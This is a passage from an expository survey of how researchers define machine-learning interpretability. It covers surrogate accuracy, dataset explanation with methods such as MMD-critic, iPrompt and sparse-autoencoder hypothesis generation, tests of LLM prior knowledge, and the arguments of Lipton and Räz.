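The tree disagrees with the model about only ten of the 100 patients, so its accuracy is between 70% and 90%. If none of those disagreements corrects a mistake, the tree repeats all 20 of the model's mistakes and adds ten of its own, which leaves it right about 70 patients. If all ten correct a mistake, it is right about 90. If the tree disagreed with the model equally often whether the model was right or wrong, two of the ten disagreements would correct a mistake and its accuracy would be 74%.

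More generally, suppose the model agrees with the labels at rate a and the surrogate agrees with the model at rate b, with both rates at least one half. The surrogate's agreement with the labels then lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. If both rates are 70%, for example, the surrogate could be right in as few as 40% of cases, which is worse than tossing a coin.

At the top of the range in the hospital example, the tree predicts better than the model it is supposed to explain, but it still gives a different prediction from the model for ten patients. If the hospital used the tree to explain the model's decisions to those patients, it would be explaining decisions the model had not made. An analyst who has the true labels should therefore report all three rates.

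Even perfect agreement between the tree and the model would not fully establish descriptive accuracy. If nearly all the older patients were retired, the tree could use retirement where the model used age, and both could give the same answers for all 100 patients.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest simulation studies as a partial way to test an interpretation method. A researcher invents a process with known relationships, generates a lot of data from it, and trains a model until it predicts new cases almost perfectly. The model has then probably learned at least some of those relationships, so the researcher can check whether the interpretation recovers them. If it doesn't, that suggests the interpretation method is at fault, although a model can sometimes predict well without learning those relationships.

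### What the definition leaves open

The definition describes an activity, so it can't be used to decide whether a given model is interpretable. With enough effort, researchers can extract some knowledge from almost any neural network. Murdoch and colleagues call interpretability by design *model-based interpretability*, which means building models that "readily provide insight into the relationships they have learned". A model might do so because it uses few parameters, or because people can interpret its parts separately or simulate it. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't specify how readily a model must provide insight to count as interpretable.

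*Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, avoids the problem by defining the field and the property it studies separately. Molnar adopts the October wording as an "umbrella term" for the field of interpretable machine learning, but keeps the person-centred definitions of Miller and of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo for interpretability itself.

The word "relevant" raises a different problem, because a correct finding can be relevant to one audience and useless to another. A statistician may value a table of gene interactions that means nothing to a patient. Under a strict reading, producing the table would be interpretable machine learning only if the statistician was the audience. Keeping accuracy separate from relevancy limits this problem, since an audience's approval cannot make a false interpretation accurate.

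Murdoch and colleagues regard using an interpretation to solve a real problem as the strongest test of its relevancy. For example, researchers looked for combinations of genes that repeatedly appeared together in the decision paths of a random forest. They identified interactions in fruit-fly embryos with 80% accuracy and found candidates for further experiments. A less direct test is to give people tasks, but these studies often use online workers instead of specialists.

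Asking participants how much they trust a model is an especially weak test of insight. Albini and colleagues describe a patient whose explanation for a high predicted risk includes a high reading on a blood test, although a low reading would have produced the same prediction. The patient may find the explanation convincing and change her habits to lower the reading. If she never finds out that this has no effect on the prediction, she may go on trusting a misleading system.

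The phrase "either contained in data or learned by the model" also leaves unclear whether a particular result is about the data or the model. The statement "asthma lowers the risk" satisfies the definition whether it describes the pneumonia model or the patients' records. Under the two accuracy criteria, a claim about the model needs only descriptive accuracy, while a claim about the data reached through a model needs predictive accuracy as well. Murdoch and colleagues apply this reasoning to the stroke rules, but the definition does not require authors to say which kind of claim they are making.

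Their term "dataset-level interpretation" can add to the confusion. It means a description of the general relationships that a model has learned, as opposed to the reasons for a single prediction, so it is still an interpretation of the model.

The phrase "contained in data" can also be unclear. In the lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions, the university's own research office had fitted a logistic regression to applicants' records. In that model, the coefficient for being Asian and not having a low income was −0.418, which lowers the odds of admission by about a third if all other inputs stay the same. When Harvard's expert later accounted for certain other variables, the effect of race on Asian applicants was no longer statistically significant. Both results can accurately describe the models that produced them, but saying which relationship the data contain requires deciding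 which variables to hold fixed. Murdoch and colleagues add that neither analysis could establish more than an association.

Schenk and Kern write that interpretation methods primarily explain the trained model, reveal less about the training data, and reveal even less about the process that generated the data. They don't test this ranking with an experiment, but it follows from the way errors can accumulate. A claim about the data depends on the model having learned correctly, and a claim about the world also depends on the data being representative. The ranking is a good default for claims that rest on a model alone, but other evidence can change it. For example, a direct count of the records may support a claim about the data more firmly than any analysis of a complicated network supports a claim about the network.

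### Whether the model replaces the data

Molnar makes a stronger claim about the model's role than Murdoch and colleagues do. In *Importance of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition, he writes that in sciences that rely on large datasets and black-box models, the model "becomes the source of knowledge instead of the data". Interpretability then makes it possible to extract the knowledge the model has captured.

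This is a fair description of how some scientists work. Nobody can read millions of genetic measurements directly, so a biologist may look at a fitted model instead. But the data are still the evidence, because a model's information about the world comes from its training data and its builders' assumptions. A researcher who doubts a relationship the model has learned has to compare it with data or run an experiment, since looking at the model again will not help.

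Molnar's chapter describes a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to treat snow in the picture as a sign of a wolf. He points out that snow might separate the animals in the training images but would not do so reliably in real use. Someone who relied on the classifier to learn about wolves would learn something false, even though they could see from the photographs that the snow was in the background.

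Molnar is more balanced in *Goals of Interpretability*, from the third edition, where he writes that interpretable machine learning is useful for learning about both the data and the model. His example of learning about the data is a study that used random forests to predict almond yields in orchards and then extracted how fertiliser affected the predicted yield. His example of learning about the model is finding out which concepts individual neurons in an image network react to. The almond study needs an accurate model of orchards, but the neuron study could succeed even if the network classifies images badly.

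### How later authors have adapted the definition

Later papers often quote the October wording with changes, some of which alter what counts as interpretation. The broader definition from Allen and colleagues also covers the model's output. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* quotes the definition without the word "relevant" and explains relevance separately. Under the shortened version, any knowledge extracted from a model would count, even if nobody had a use for it.

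Other papers keep relevancy but define it differently. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* defines relevant knowledge as knowledge that can contribute to what a discipline knows about its subject. This suits the biologist but would exclude many audits, since discovering that one bank's model discriminates need not add anything to economics. In *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, which is about finding groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment, relevancy means describing the results in a way that decision-makers can reasonably understand. This is a weaker requirement than insight, because a doctor could easily understand a statement that tall patients respond slightly better and still learn nothing that helps her choose a treatment.

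Albini and colleagues adopt the term "descriptive accuracy" but use "predictive accuracy" differently from Murdoch and colleagues. Murdoch and colleagues use it for how well the model matches the data, which is 80% in the hospital example. Albini and colleagues apply it to the predictions that an explanation produces and link it closely to how faithfully the explanation imitates the model. In their sense, the tree's predictive accuracy could be its agreement with the patients' outcomes, which is between 70% and 90%, or its agreement with the model, which is 90%. Readers who see a figure for "predictive accuracy" therefore need to check which two things were compared.

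*The more polypersonal the better* (Kudrjashov, Zykova and colleagues, 2025) shortens the definition to the ability to extract relevant knowledge from a model, leaving out what the knowledge is about. It also claims that the definition has nothing to do with the causes of particular decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the journal text, in which Murdoch and colleagues devote a section to explaining individual predictions.

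Their own experiment nevertheless fits the words they left out. They took a Russian language model and trained it on a mixture of ordinary sentences and sentences with an invented grammatical rule, under which a verb also takes an ending that agrees with its object. An added layer of the network represented the two kinds of sentence differently. Because the researchers had put the rule into the data themselves, they didn't need a model to discover it, but they did learn how the network had stored it.

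## Interpretability as the explanation of datasets

The researchers who trained a Russian language model on an invented verb rule knew what was in their data because they had put it there. More often, someone has a million customer reviews or a hospital's clinical notes and wants to know what patterns they contain. Some researchers count finding such patterns as interpretability, even when the goal isn't to understand a model.

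### Definitions that include data

Allen and colleagues call machine learning interpretable when people use it to gain understandable insights into "data, the learned model, or the model output". An insight into data therefore counts even if it reveals nothing about a model.

The best argument for such a broad definition comes from *unsupervised learning*, in which a program looks for structure in data with no outcome to predict. In 2000, researchers used a clustering program to group breast tumours by the activity of their genes. This revealed subtypes of the disease and led to new ways of diagnosing and treating it. Doctors wanted to understand the tumours rather than the program, so a definition restricted to understanding models would leave this work out.

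Allen and colleagues go further and call all unsupervised methods interpretable by design, because their purpose is to find structure that gives people insight into data. This is too broad, because a method can fail at its purpose. For example, a program could sort a million records into 500 groups that nobody can describe. Allen and colleagues themselves mention that researchers may need a second analysis to find out which features separate the groups.

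In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) adapt the definition by Murdoch and colleagues, which Singh co-wrote, by replacing "machine-learning model" with "LLM" (large language model). They stress that the new definition covers both interpreting an LLM and using one to generate explanations. One of their two main research priorities is *dataset explanation*, in which an LLM helps to analyse a new dataset. They write that the goal of mechanistic interpretability is to understand the model, whereas dataset explanation uses the model to understand patterns in the data.

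Replacing those words changes the definition more than it seems to. A biologist who trains a random forest on genetic measurements can assume that whatever it learned came from those measurements and her own modelling choices. An LLM has already been trained on a vast amount of other text. If someone gives it pneumonia records and it outputs that older patients die more often, that claim may come from the records or from medical websites in its training data.

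### Typical and unusual examples

One way to describe a dataset is to show people a few of its records. In the slides for *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), Kim, Khanna and Koyejo imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what they are like. Typical images, called *prototypes*, give a rough idea but leave out whatever is unusual. Kim and colleagues therefore add *criticisms*, records that the prototypes represent badly.

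Their program, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes that make a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy small. For n records x, m prototypes z and a function k that measures how similar two records are, its square is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

In an invented example, a dataset has 45 pictures of cats, 45 of dogs and 10 of foxes, and k is 1 for two pictures of the same species and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between each species' share of the dataset and its share of the prototypes. With one cat and one dog as prototypes, the result is 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.015. With two cats it is 0.515, so the program chooses a cat and a dog over two cats.

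To find criticisms, the program compares a record's average similarity to the whole dataset with its average similarity to the prototypes. The gap is 0.10 for a fox and −0.05 for a cat or a dog, so the program picks a fox. Real applications use graded similarities, which also let the program pick an unusual dog.

Many earlier methods looked only for typical examples, as Jitkrittum (2017) notes in slides on the paper. Kim and colleagues report that the selected examples helped people in a pilot study. They also built a classifier that labels each new item by its nearest prototype, and it was competitive with other methods.

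This paper is largely about understanding data. It defines interpretability in terms of predicting a method's results, but people quote that definition when discussing how to understand models.

Prototypes are real records, so they contain no content fabricated by the program. But the reader still has to work out what they have in common, which is harder with long documents than with pictures of cats.

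### Searching for a sentence that predicts the data

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, have a language model put the pattern into words. They start with pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "2 5" with "7" and "3 1" with "4", and look for a sentence that explains how the outputs depend on the inputs. They leave the language model's weights fixed and search for the sentence ŝ that satisfies

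ŝ = argmax Σ f(render(s, xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here "render" combines a candidate sentence s with one example, and f is the log-probability that the language model gives to the resulting text. In effect, a sentence scores higher when it makes the right answers more probable. If "Add the inputs" led the model to give the two right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it would score about −0.3, the sum of their logarithms. A vague sentence that led to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would score about −3.9.

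There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so iPrompt searches by repeating three steps. First, the language model takes some examples and generates candidates, such as "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order". Second, iPrompt scores each candidate on the data and keeps the best few. Third, it cuts each of these off at a random point and has the language model write a new ending, so that "Sum in order" might become "Sum the numbers".

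The researchers tested the method on tasks with known rules, using GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the highest-ranked explanation was correct.

| Tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt, an earlier search method | Asking the language model once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| Language tasks, first collection | 37 | 7 | 1 |
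| Language tasks, second collection | 28 | 8 | 1 |

The scoring was lenient, since an explanation counted as correct if it contained a suitable keyword. For example, "Create a function named 'sum'" passed for addition. But the method cannot recover a rule that the language model cannot follow, and GPT-J often failed even when given the correct instruction. Later language models follow instructions far better, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

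### Describing how two collections differ

Many questions about data are comparisons, such as how this year's complaints differ from last year's. Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, search for a sentence that is true of texts in one collection more often than in another. If "mentions feelings of paranoia" were true of 12% of patients' reports about one drug and 4% of those about another, the difference would be eight percentage points.

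One use of the method is to find out which inputs activate a neuron in a network. The first collection holds texts that activate the neuron, and the second holds texts that don't. The procedure is the same as for two sets of complaints, but the result describes a model. So whether someone is explaining data or a model can depend only on how they chose the two collections.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the user's goal, such as understanding a drug's side effects, as an input. A good description must be valid, meaning that the difference is real, and relevant to the goal. To test validity, the researchers generated pairs of collections with known differences. Systems that received the goal were correct 12% more often on these pairs, and on real problems they proposed relevant descriptions 31% more often.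 A goal can improve accuracy on the generated pairs just by narrowing the search, so the improvement does not show that the systems read the texts more carefully.

### Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder

A language model that proposes explanations by reading examples can consider only a few at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that avoids this limit by using the language model only at the end. The user supplies texts and a target, such as headlines and how many people clicked on them, and receives statements about what predicts the target.

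The method first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used embeddings with 1,536 numbers. An embedding contains a lot of information about the text, but a single number in it usually has no clear meaning.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the embedding as a longer or shorter list in which nearly every entry is zero. For an embedding e, it computes

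z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line multiplies the embedding by a table of weights to get M numbers, one for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative numbers to zero. The second line approximates the embedding using the few features that remain. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to reduce the squared error ‖e − ê‖² across the dataset.

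Because each text may use only k features, the autoencoder does best if each feature stands for something that recurs in many texts. A headline about a dog's shocked owner might activate one feature for animals and another for surprise. Researchers have found that features often match human concepts, although nothing in the formula requires it. Training doesn't involve the target, so the autoencoder finds the same features whether the user wants to predict clicks or something else.

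The next step selects features that predict the target y. Movva and colleagues put the features of all N texts in a table Z and fit a regression that minimises

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

The second term penalises large coefficients and makes many of them exactly zero. The program adjusts λ until the desired number of features, for example 20, is left.

A language model then names each selected feature by comparing ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. It writes several descriptions of what sets the strong ones apart. A second language model judges which of 100 strong and 100 weak texts fit each description, and the program keeps the description that best separates the two groups.

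#### When a description inherits a feature's predictive power

A feature may predict clicks although its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can be lost. Let Z now be 1 if a feature is active and 0 if it isn't, let Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the description, and let the target Y lie between 0 and 1. The *separation score* S is the difference in the average target between texts with and without the property, ignoring its sign. Then

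S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

δ = (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr(Ẑ = 0), Pr(Z = 0)}

Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description, and precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature. Suppose each group makes up 10% of headlines, and recall and precision are both 90%. Then δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If a feature has a separation score of 0.16, the formula guarantees that its description scores at least 0.05. If recall and precision fall to 80%, δ rises to 0.22 and the formula guarantees nothing for this feature, though the description may still predict well.

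The feature has to predict the target, and the description has to match the feature. Murdoch and colleagues similarly require both predictive and descriptive accuracy.

#### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the US Congress. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis, and the researchers put all 20 hypotheses into one regression. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025.

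Fifteen hypotheses passed on each dataset, for a total of 45 out of 60. Three other methods produced 24, 23 and 20 that passed. If none of the 60 hypotheses were true, about 0.15 would pass on average. The 15 that failed are not necessarily false, since a hypothesis can also fail because it repeats what others in the same regression already cover.

For example, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. But all 20 headline hypotheses together predicted only moderately well which of two headlines would get more clicks, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

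On restaurant reviews, a competing method predicted ratings slightly better, but one of its strongest hypotheses was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This nearly repeats the rating, so a restaurant owner learns nothing from it. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning, aggressive staff or dishonest business practices.

The more informative comparison is with an older statistical approach, which used 300 phrases that economists had compiled to distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. A regression on counts of those phrases scored 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. For instance, the phrase "oil companies" indicates a Democrat, but only the corresponding hypothesis specifies that the speaker is criticising them. Analysing the speeches with HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes,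 compared with about $70 and 15 hours for the most expensive competing method.

### Explaining the data that train language models

Developers train language models partly on *preference data*, which records people's choices of the better of two responses to a prompt. A model trained on these choices can develop behaviors that nobody intended, so developers have a practical reason to find out which traits of a response the choices favor.

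Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress such a dataset into a short list of written principles and test whether an AI annotator that follows them makes the same choices as people did. They describe the list as an interpretable representation of the dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, adapt the sparse autoencoder and report better results than this method. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train the autoencoder on the difference. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair.

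*What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes what a dataset can measure from what its annotators preferred. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the dataset can't show whether people like formality. Two of the seven datasets analysed in the paper, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instructions but measured different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content, and came from one model that had been told to give four answers reflecting diverse values. Researchers can find out what a dataset is able to measure before paying anyone to choose between responses.

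The preferences also conflicted. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after accounting for length. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Mixing the two would train a model on contradictory signals.

Movva, Milli and colleagues found that the features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, against 0.766 for a large model trained for that purpose. Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair. However, 33% matched one of four inactive features chosen at random, so a good part of the agreement could be coincidence. They also relabeled harmful LMArena examples, which improved safety by 37% on a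 standard test without reducing overall performance.

They warn that a feature may only correlate with what annotators actually liked. That matters less than usual for this purpose, because a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not the feature caused anyone's choice.

The dataset can also consist of language models' answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares responses from different models and finds, for example, that Grok-4 asks for more context much more often than GPT-5. This comparison explains a collection of texts, but anyone choosing between Grok-4 and GPT-5 would read it as a finding about the models.

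### The boundary with statistics

Murdoch and colleagues excluded the interpretation of data in general from their definition because it would cover everything from designing an experiment to drawing the final charts. They write that interpretability in this broader sense is "not substantially different" from data science and applied statistics.

If people who call dataset explanation interpretability are right, they have given an old subject a new name. Their opponents would need a definition of interpretability that excludes at least some ordinary statistics. Regression tables and histograms are useful for testing proposed definitions, since statisticians used both long before anyone spoke of interpretable machine learning.

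| Proposed requirement | Regression table | Histogram |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model produced the result | Admitted, because a regression is a fitted model | Excluded if someone only counted records |
| People can read the result | Admitted for readers who know some statistics | Admitted |
| Someone checked the result on held-out data | Admitted if someone did | Admitted if someone did |

Requiring a learned model excludes only the histogram, and does so inconsistently. Singh, Inala and colleagues count a ChatGPT tool that draws charts from uploaded data as dataset explanation. A histogram of patients' ages would then be dataset explanation if an LLM wrote the code for it, but statistics if a nurse drew the same chart in a spreadsheet. Murdoch and colleagues also allow histograms as a way to display what someone has extracted from a model.

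The finished result can also be independent of the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that once someone has identified a concept, they can label the data for it directly. An editor who suspected that questions put readers off could have tested this on the Upworthy headlines without an autoencoder and obtained the same kind of evidence.

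It is sensible to require that explanations be readable, but this requirement separates good explanations from bad ones within both fields. Nearly every chart in a statistics textbook meets it, though an embedding's 1,536 numbers do not.

Checking on held-out data does not define a separate field either, since statisticians do it too. Requiring this check would also exclude much of the work Allen and colleagues want to include, because they complain that researchers seldom validate their interpretations, which is harder than validating predictions. The check is also unnecessary when a simple count can settle a claim about a finite dataset.

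A regression table that someone has checked on new data meets all three requirements, so the objection holds against any claim that explaining a dataset is a different kind of activity from statistics.

Before fitting an ordinary regression, someone has to choose the variables. Headlines don't come with variables, and what is new in HypotheSAEs is that it proposes some, such as whether the headline mentions being shocked. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, while other methods may work better when people already know which concept they want. But finding new variables doesn't separate this work from statistics, because statisticians have long used factor analysis and clustering to find new variables, which they then named by hand.

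Social scientists who use these methods mostly call them "hypothesis generation". Slides from a 2026 conference of the NBER, an American economic research organisation, recommend using machine learning to discover what to measure and then analysing it with conventional economic tools. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise generates many hypotheses and formally tests them. Its features come from an autoencoder that others had trained on outside text, so researchers have not fitted the list of possible hypotheses to the data they will test. However, the list may lack concepts peculiar to those data.

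Newer work is even closer to statistics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers choose which variables to hold fixed when they select features. The analysts of Harvard's admissions records disagreed about the same choice. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses the features themselves as the variables to hold fixed.

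### Telling the dataset from prior knowledge

Unlike ordinary regression software, a language model has already been trained on text about the Titanic. If it reports that women were more likely to survive, the statement is true of the passenger records but also appears in many books, so its truth is not evidence that the model used the records.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested this by changing the evidence. They trained additive models like the one for pneumonia, wrote out each graph as text, and had GPT-4 describe it. GPT-4 could mostly read the graphs, giving the correct value in 64 of 75 cases and finding the largest jump in 27 of 31. For the Titanic, it reported that being female raised the chance of survival and mentioned the "women and children first" policy. They then swapped the values for men and women, and GPT-4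 reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called the finding counterintuitive. When they turned every graph upside down in a model that identifies a species of iris, GPT-4's description changed accordingly.

GPT-4 therefore took the direction of these effects from the graphs. The evacuation policy, which appears in no graph, must have come from its training. GPT-4 wrongly suggested that other variables might explain the reversed result, which the researchers had created by swapping two numbers. Bordt and colleagues call their evidence "far from conclusive", and two altered models are too few to show how often GPT-4 would ignore a graph that contradicts its training data.

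The two sources are harder to separate when GPT-4 explains a pattern. In the pneumonia model, it identified that risk falls at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and suggested that these patients may have received more aggressive care. The pneumonia records were not online, but papers had described them and used the same reasoning to explain the asthma finding, so GPT-4 may have worked out the explanation or repeated a familiar one.

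Singh, Morris and colleagues used a different control for iPrompt. They gave a language model trained on scientific text the names of chemical compounds, labelled "Yes" if toxic to a particular biological target and "No" otherwise. The highest-ranked explanation mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs. It never mentioned toxicity in 36 runs with empty inputs and outputs. The true rate without data is therefore unlikely to be above about 8%, so the model's general tendency to mention toxicity does not explain the 67%.

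However, this control removed the compound names along with the labels. A list of industrial chemicals might suggest toxicity regardless of the labels. Keeping the names and shuffling the labels would be a better test, because it would remove only the connection between them.

The same method did less well with proteins, which the model received only as long sequences of amino acids. For one pair of protein groups, a relevant keyword appeared among the top 20 explanations in 83% of runs, compared with 23% when the data was empty. For the other pair, the figures were 33% and 23%. With only 12 runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

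A planted pattern is most informative if nobody would guess it. Movva, Peng and colleagues labelled Wikipedia articles "1" if they belonged to one of the five most common detailed topics and "0" otherwise. The five included episodes of *The Simpsons* and roads in the north-eastern United States, which there is no obvious reason to group together. HypotheSAEs recovered two of the five topics exactly and came close on the other three, for example by describing the roads as being in New York State. Two methods that relied more on language models produced two and three hypotheses, respectively, that were unrelated to any of the five topics.

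Relying on prior knowledge is not always a fault, because a guess that passes a fair test on the data is as well supported as a pattern someone found by reading the data. Singh, Morris and colleagues also ran iPrompt without showing the language model any examples while it proposed explanations. On arithmetic, a measure of how highly the correct answer ranked fell only from 0.56 to 0.40, because the model could think of likely rules unaided and iPrompt then scored them on the data. On the language tasks, the measure fell from 0.28 to 0.015.

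The test is less fair when a language model also does the labelling. To check that Democrats more often criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, HypotheSAEs uses GPT-4o-mini to decide which held-out speeches contain such criticism. GPT-4o-mini doesn't see the speaker's party but may infer it from other parts of the speech, and may then be more likely to find the criticism in a speech that sounds Democratic. Using held-out speeches would not remove this bias, because the same model labels them all. Researchers could detect it by having people label a sample of isolated passages, with no other clues to the party.

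## The view that no single definition will do

Lipton argues that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas, and that papers which call a model interpretable without specifying which one applies only look scientific. Researchers use the word when a doctor can predict a pneumonia model's output, when a biologist uses a random forest to learn about genes, and when an editor finds out which headlines get clicks. Philosophers have since refined Lipton's view, and some computer scientists reject it.

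### Five aims and several notions

On Lipton's account, people ask for interpretations when a model's formal objective, usually to predict well on test data, leaves out something they care about. An employer may want a hiring program to be ethical and legal as well as good at picking productive people, but a program can't directly maximise ethics or legality. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature:

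- Trust. If this means confidence that the model predicts well, accurate test results are enough and an interpretation adds nothing. It can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, which depends on whether the model makes mistakes in cases that people would get right.
- Causality. Researchers hope that a model's associations will suggest causes, which they can then test by experiment.
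- Transferability. People want a model to keep working when conditions change. Borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no better able to repay.
- Informativeness. A diagnosis program may help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this reveals nothing about its inner workings.
- Fair and ethical decisions. A good accuracy figure is little assurance that a program doesn't discriminate by race.

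Lipton's list covers all three objects that people might want to interpret. Fairness in this sense concerns the model, causality concerns the world, and informativeness also includes the work of researchers who train a model to predict an outcome when their real goal is to explore the data.

The properties meant to serve these aims vary just as much. Lipton divides them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency can mean that a person could simulate the whole model, that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning (*decomposability*), or that people understand how the training procedure behaves (*algorithmic transparency*). Post hoc interpretations include written explanations, pictures and examples that the model treats as similar. Humans are interpretable only in the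 post hoc sense, because they can explain their decisions in words but nobody can follow what their brains do.

### Are linear models more interpretable than deep networks?

Lipton tests the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. His answer depends on the notion.

| Notion | Linear model | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Possible with few inputs, but not with thousands | A compact network may be easier to simulate than a very large linear model |
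| Decomposability | Lost if the inputs are heavily engineered, which is often necessary to match a network's accuracy | Inputs are usually close to the raw data, so their meaning is plain |
| Algorithmic transparency | People can prove that training reaches a unique solution | Nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem |
| Post hoc interpretation | Offers less to analyse | Learns representations that people can visualise, describe or cluster |

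Lipton's case for networks is weakest on decomposability. His definition requires inputs, parameters and calculations all to be meaningful, and a network's individual weights usually are not. But the table still shows that linear models are not more interpretable in every sense.

He also warns that a linear model's weights can be fragile. The association between flu and vaccination, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age. In these invented figures, older people are more likely both to catch flu and to get vaccinated:

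| | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Younger people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) |

A linear regression with vaccination as its only input gives vaccination a weight of +2.2 percentage points. Adding age group as an input changes that weight to −3.5.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts that this is a real problem, but only for using a model to understand the world, which he distinguishes from understanding the model itself. Both flu regressions are easy to understand as functions, and the changed sign causes trouble only for someone who wants to learn about flu. This is a good reply for people who want to understand a model, but it doesn't help those who read the weight as a fact about vaccination, and many people use linear models that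 way.

### Four models that people already call interpretable

Räz examines four kinds of model with a reputation for being interpretable to find out what they have in common, whereas most philosophers who write about interpretability start with black boxes. He considers only *functional interpretability*, or how well someone grasps the function a trained model computes, and sets aside how accurate that function is and how training produced it.

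In a linear model, raising an input by one unit has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows the effect at one point knows it at every point. A decision tree splits the possible inputs into regions and makes one constant prediction in each. A reader can't infer the prediction in one region from the prediction in another, so they have to start with the whole tree and work down. Small trees are generally neither linear nor continuous, and their predictions need not rise or fall steadily as an input increases, so none of these properties can define interpretability for both families. The only functions that belong to both are constants, which give the same prediction for every input.

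The other two kinds are more flexible. Generalised additive models add up one curve per input, much like the pneumonia model without its terms for pairs. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use pieces that are zero on one side of a threshold and slope on the other, and can multiply these pieces together. An invented term for a patient's risk might be

(age − 65)₊ × (90 − oxygen)₊

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. For a 75-year-old with an oxygen reading of 85, the term is 10 × 5 = 50. For a 60-year-old it is zero whatever the oxygen reading. The thresholds divide patients into groups as a tree does, while the slopes resemble a linear model.

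To keep models from becoming too complicated, MARS adds a penalty for using more variables to a penalty for making more splits. No theory determines how many extra splits should count as much as one extra variable. Räz concludes that even this combined penalty still involves two kinds of simplicity and leaves the modeller to choose between them.

He finds that a function is generally harder to grasp if it has more inputs, if the model is larger, if the curves for single inputs are more irregular, or if inputs interact in more complicated ways. These factors can't easily be combined into one score. For example, a small tree may let several inputs interact and still be easier to read than an additive model with irregular curves.

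Räz calls this variety benign and disagrees with Lipton that it makes interpretability ill-defined. He points out that mathematicians also use different methods to prove different theorems and can still check each proof. But mathematicians largely share a standard for what counts as a valid proof. Räz's four cases likewise show different ways of reaching one goal, grasping how a function behaves. They are good evidence against a single score for interpretability, but they don't rule out a single definition of that goal. His evidence comes from analysing the models' form, not from testing how well people understand them.

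### Interpretation as something done to an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, do offer a general definition. They define interpretation as something a person does to an explanation, rather than to a model or to data, to produce another, more understandable explanation.

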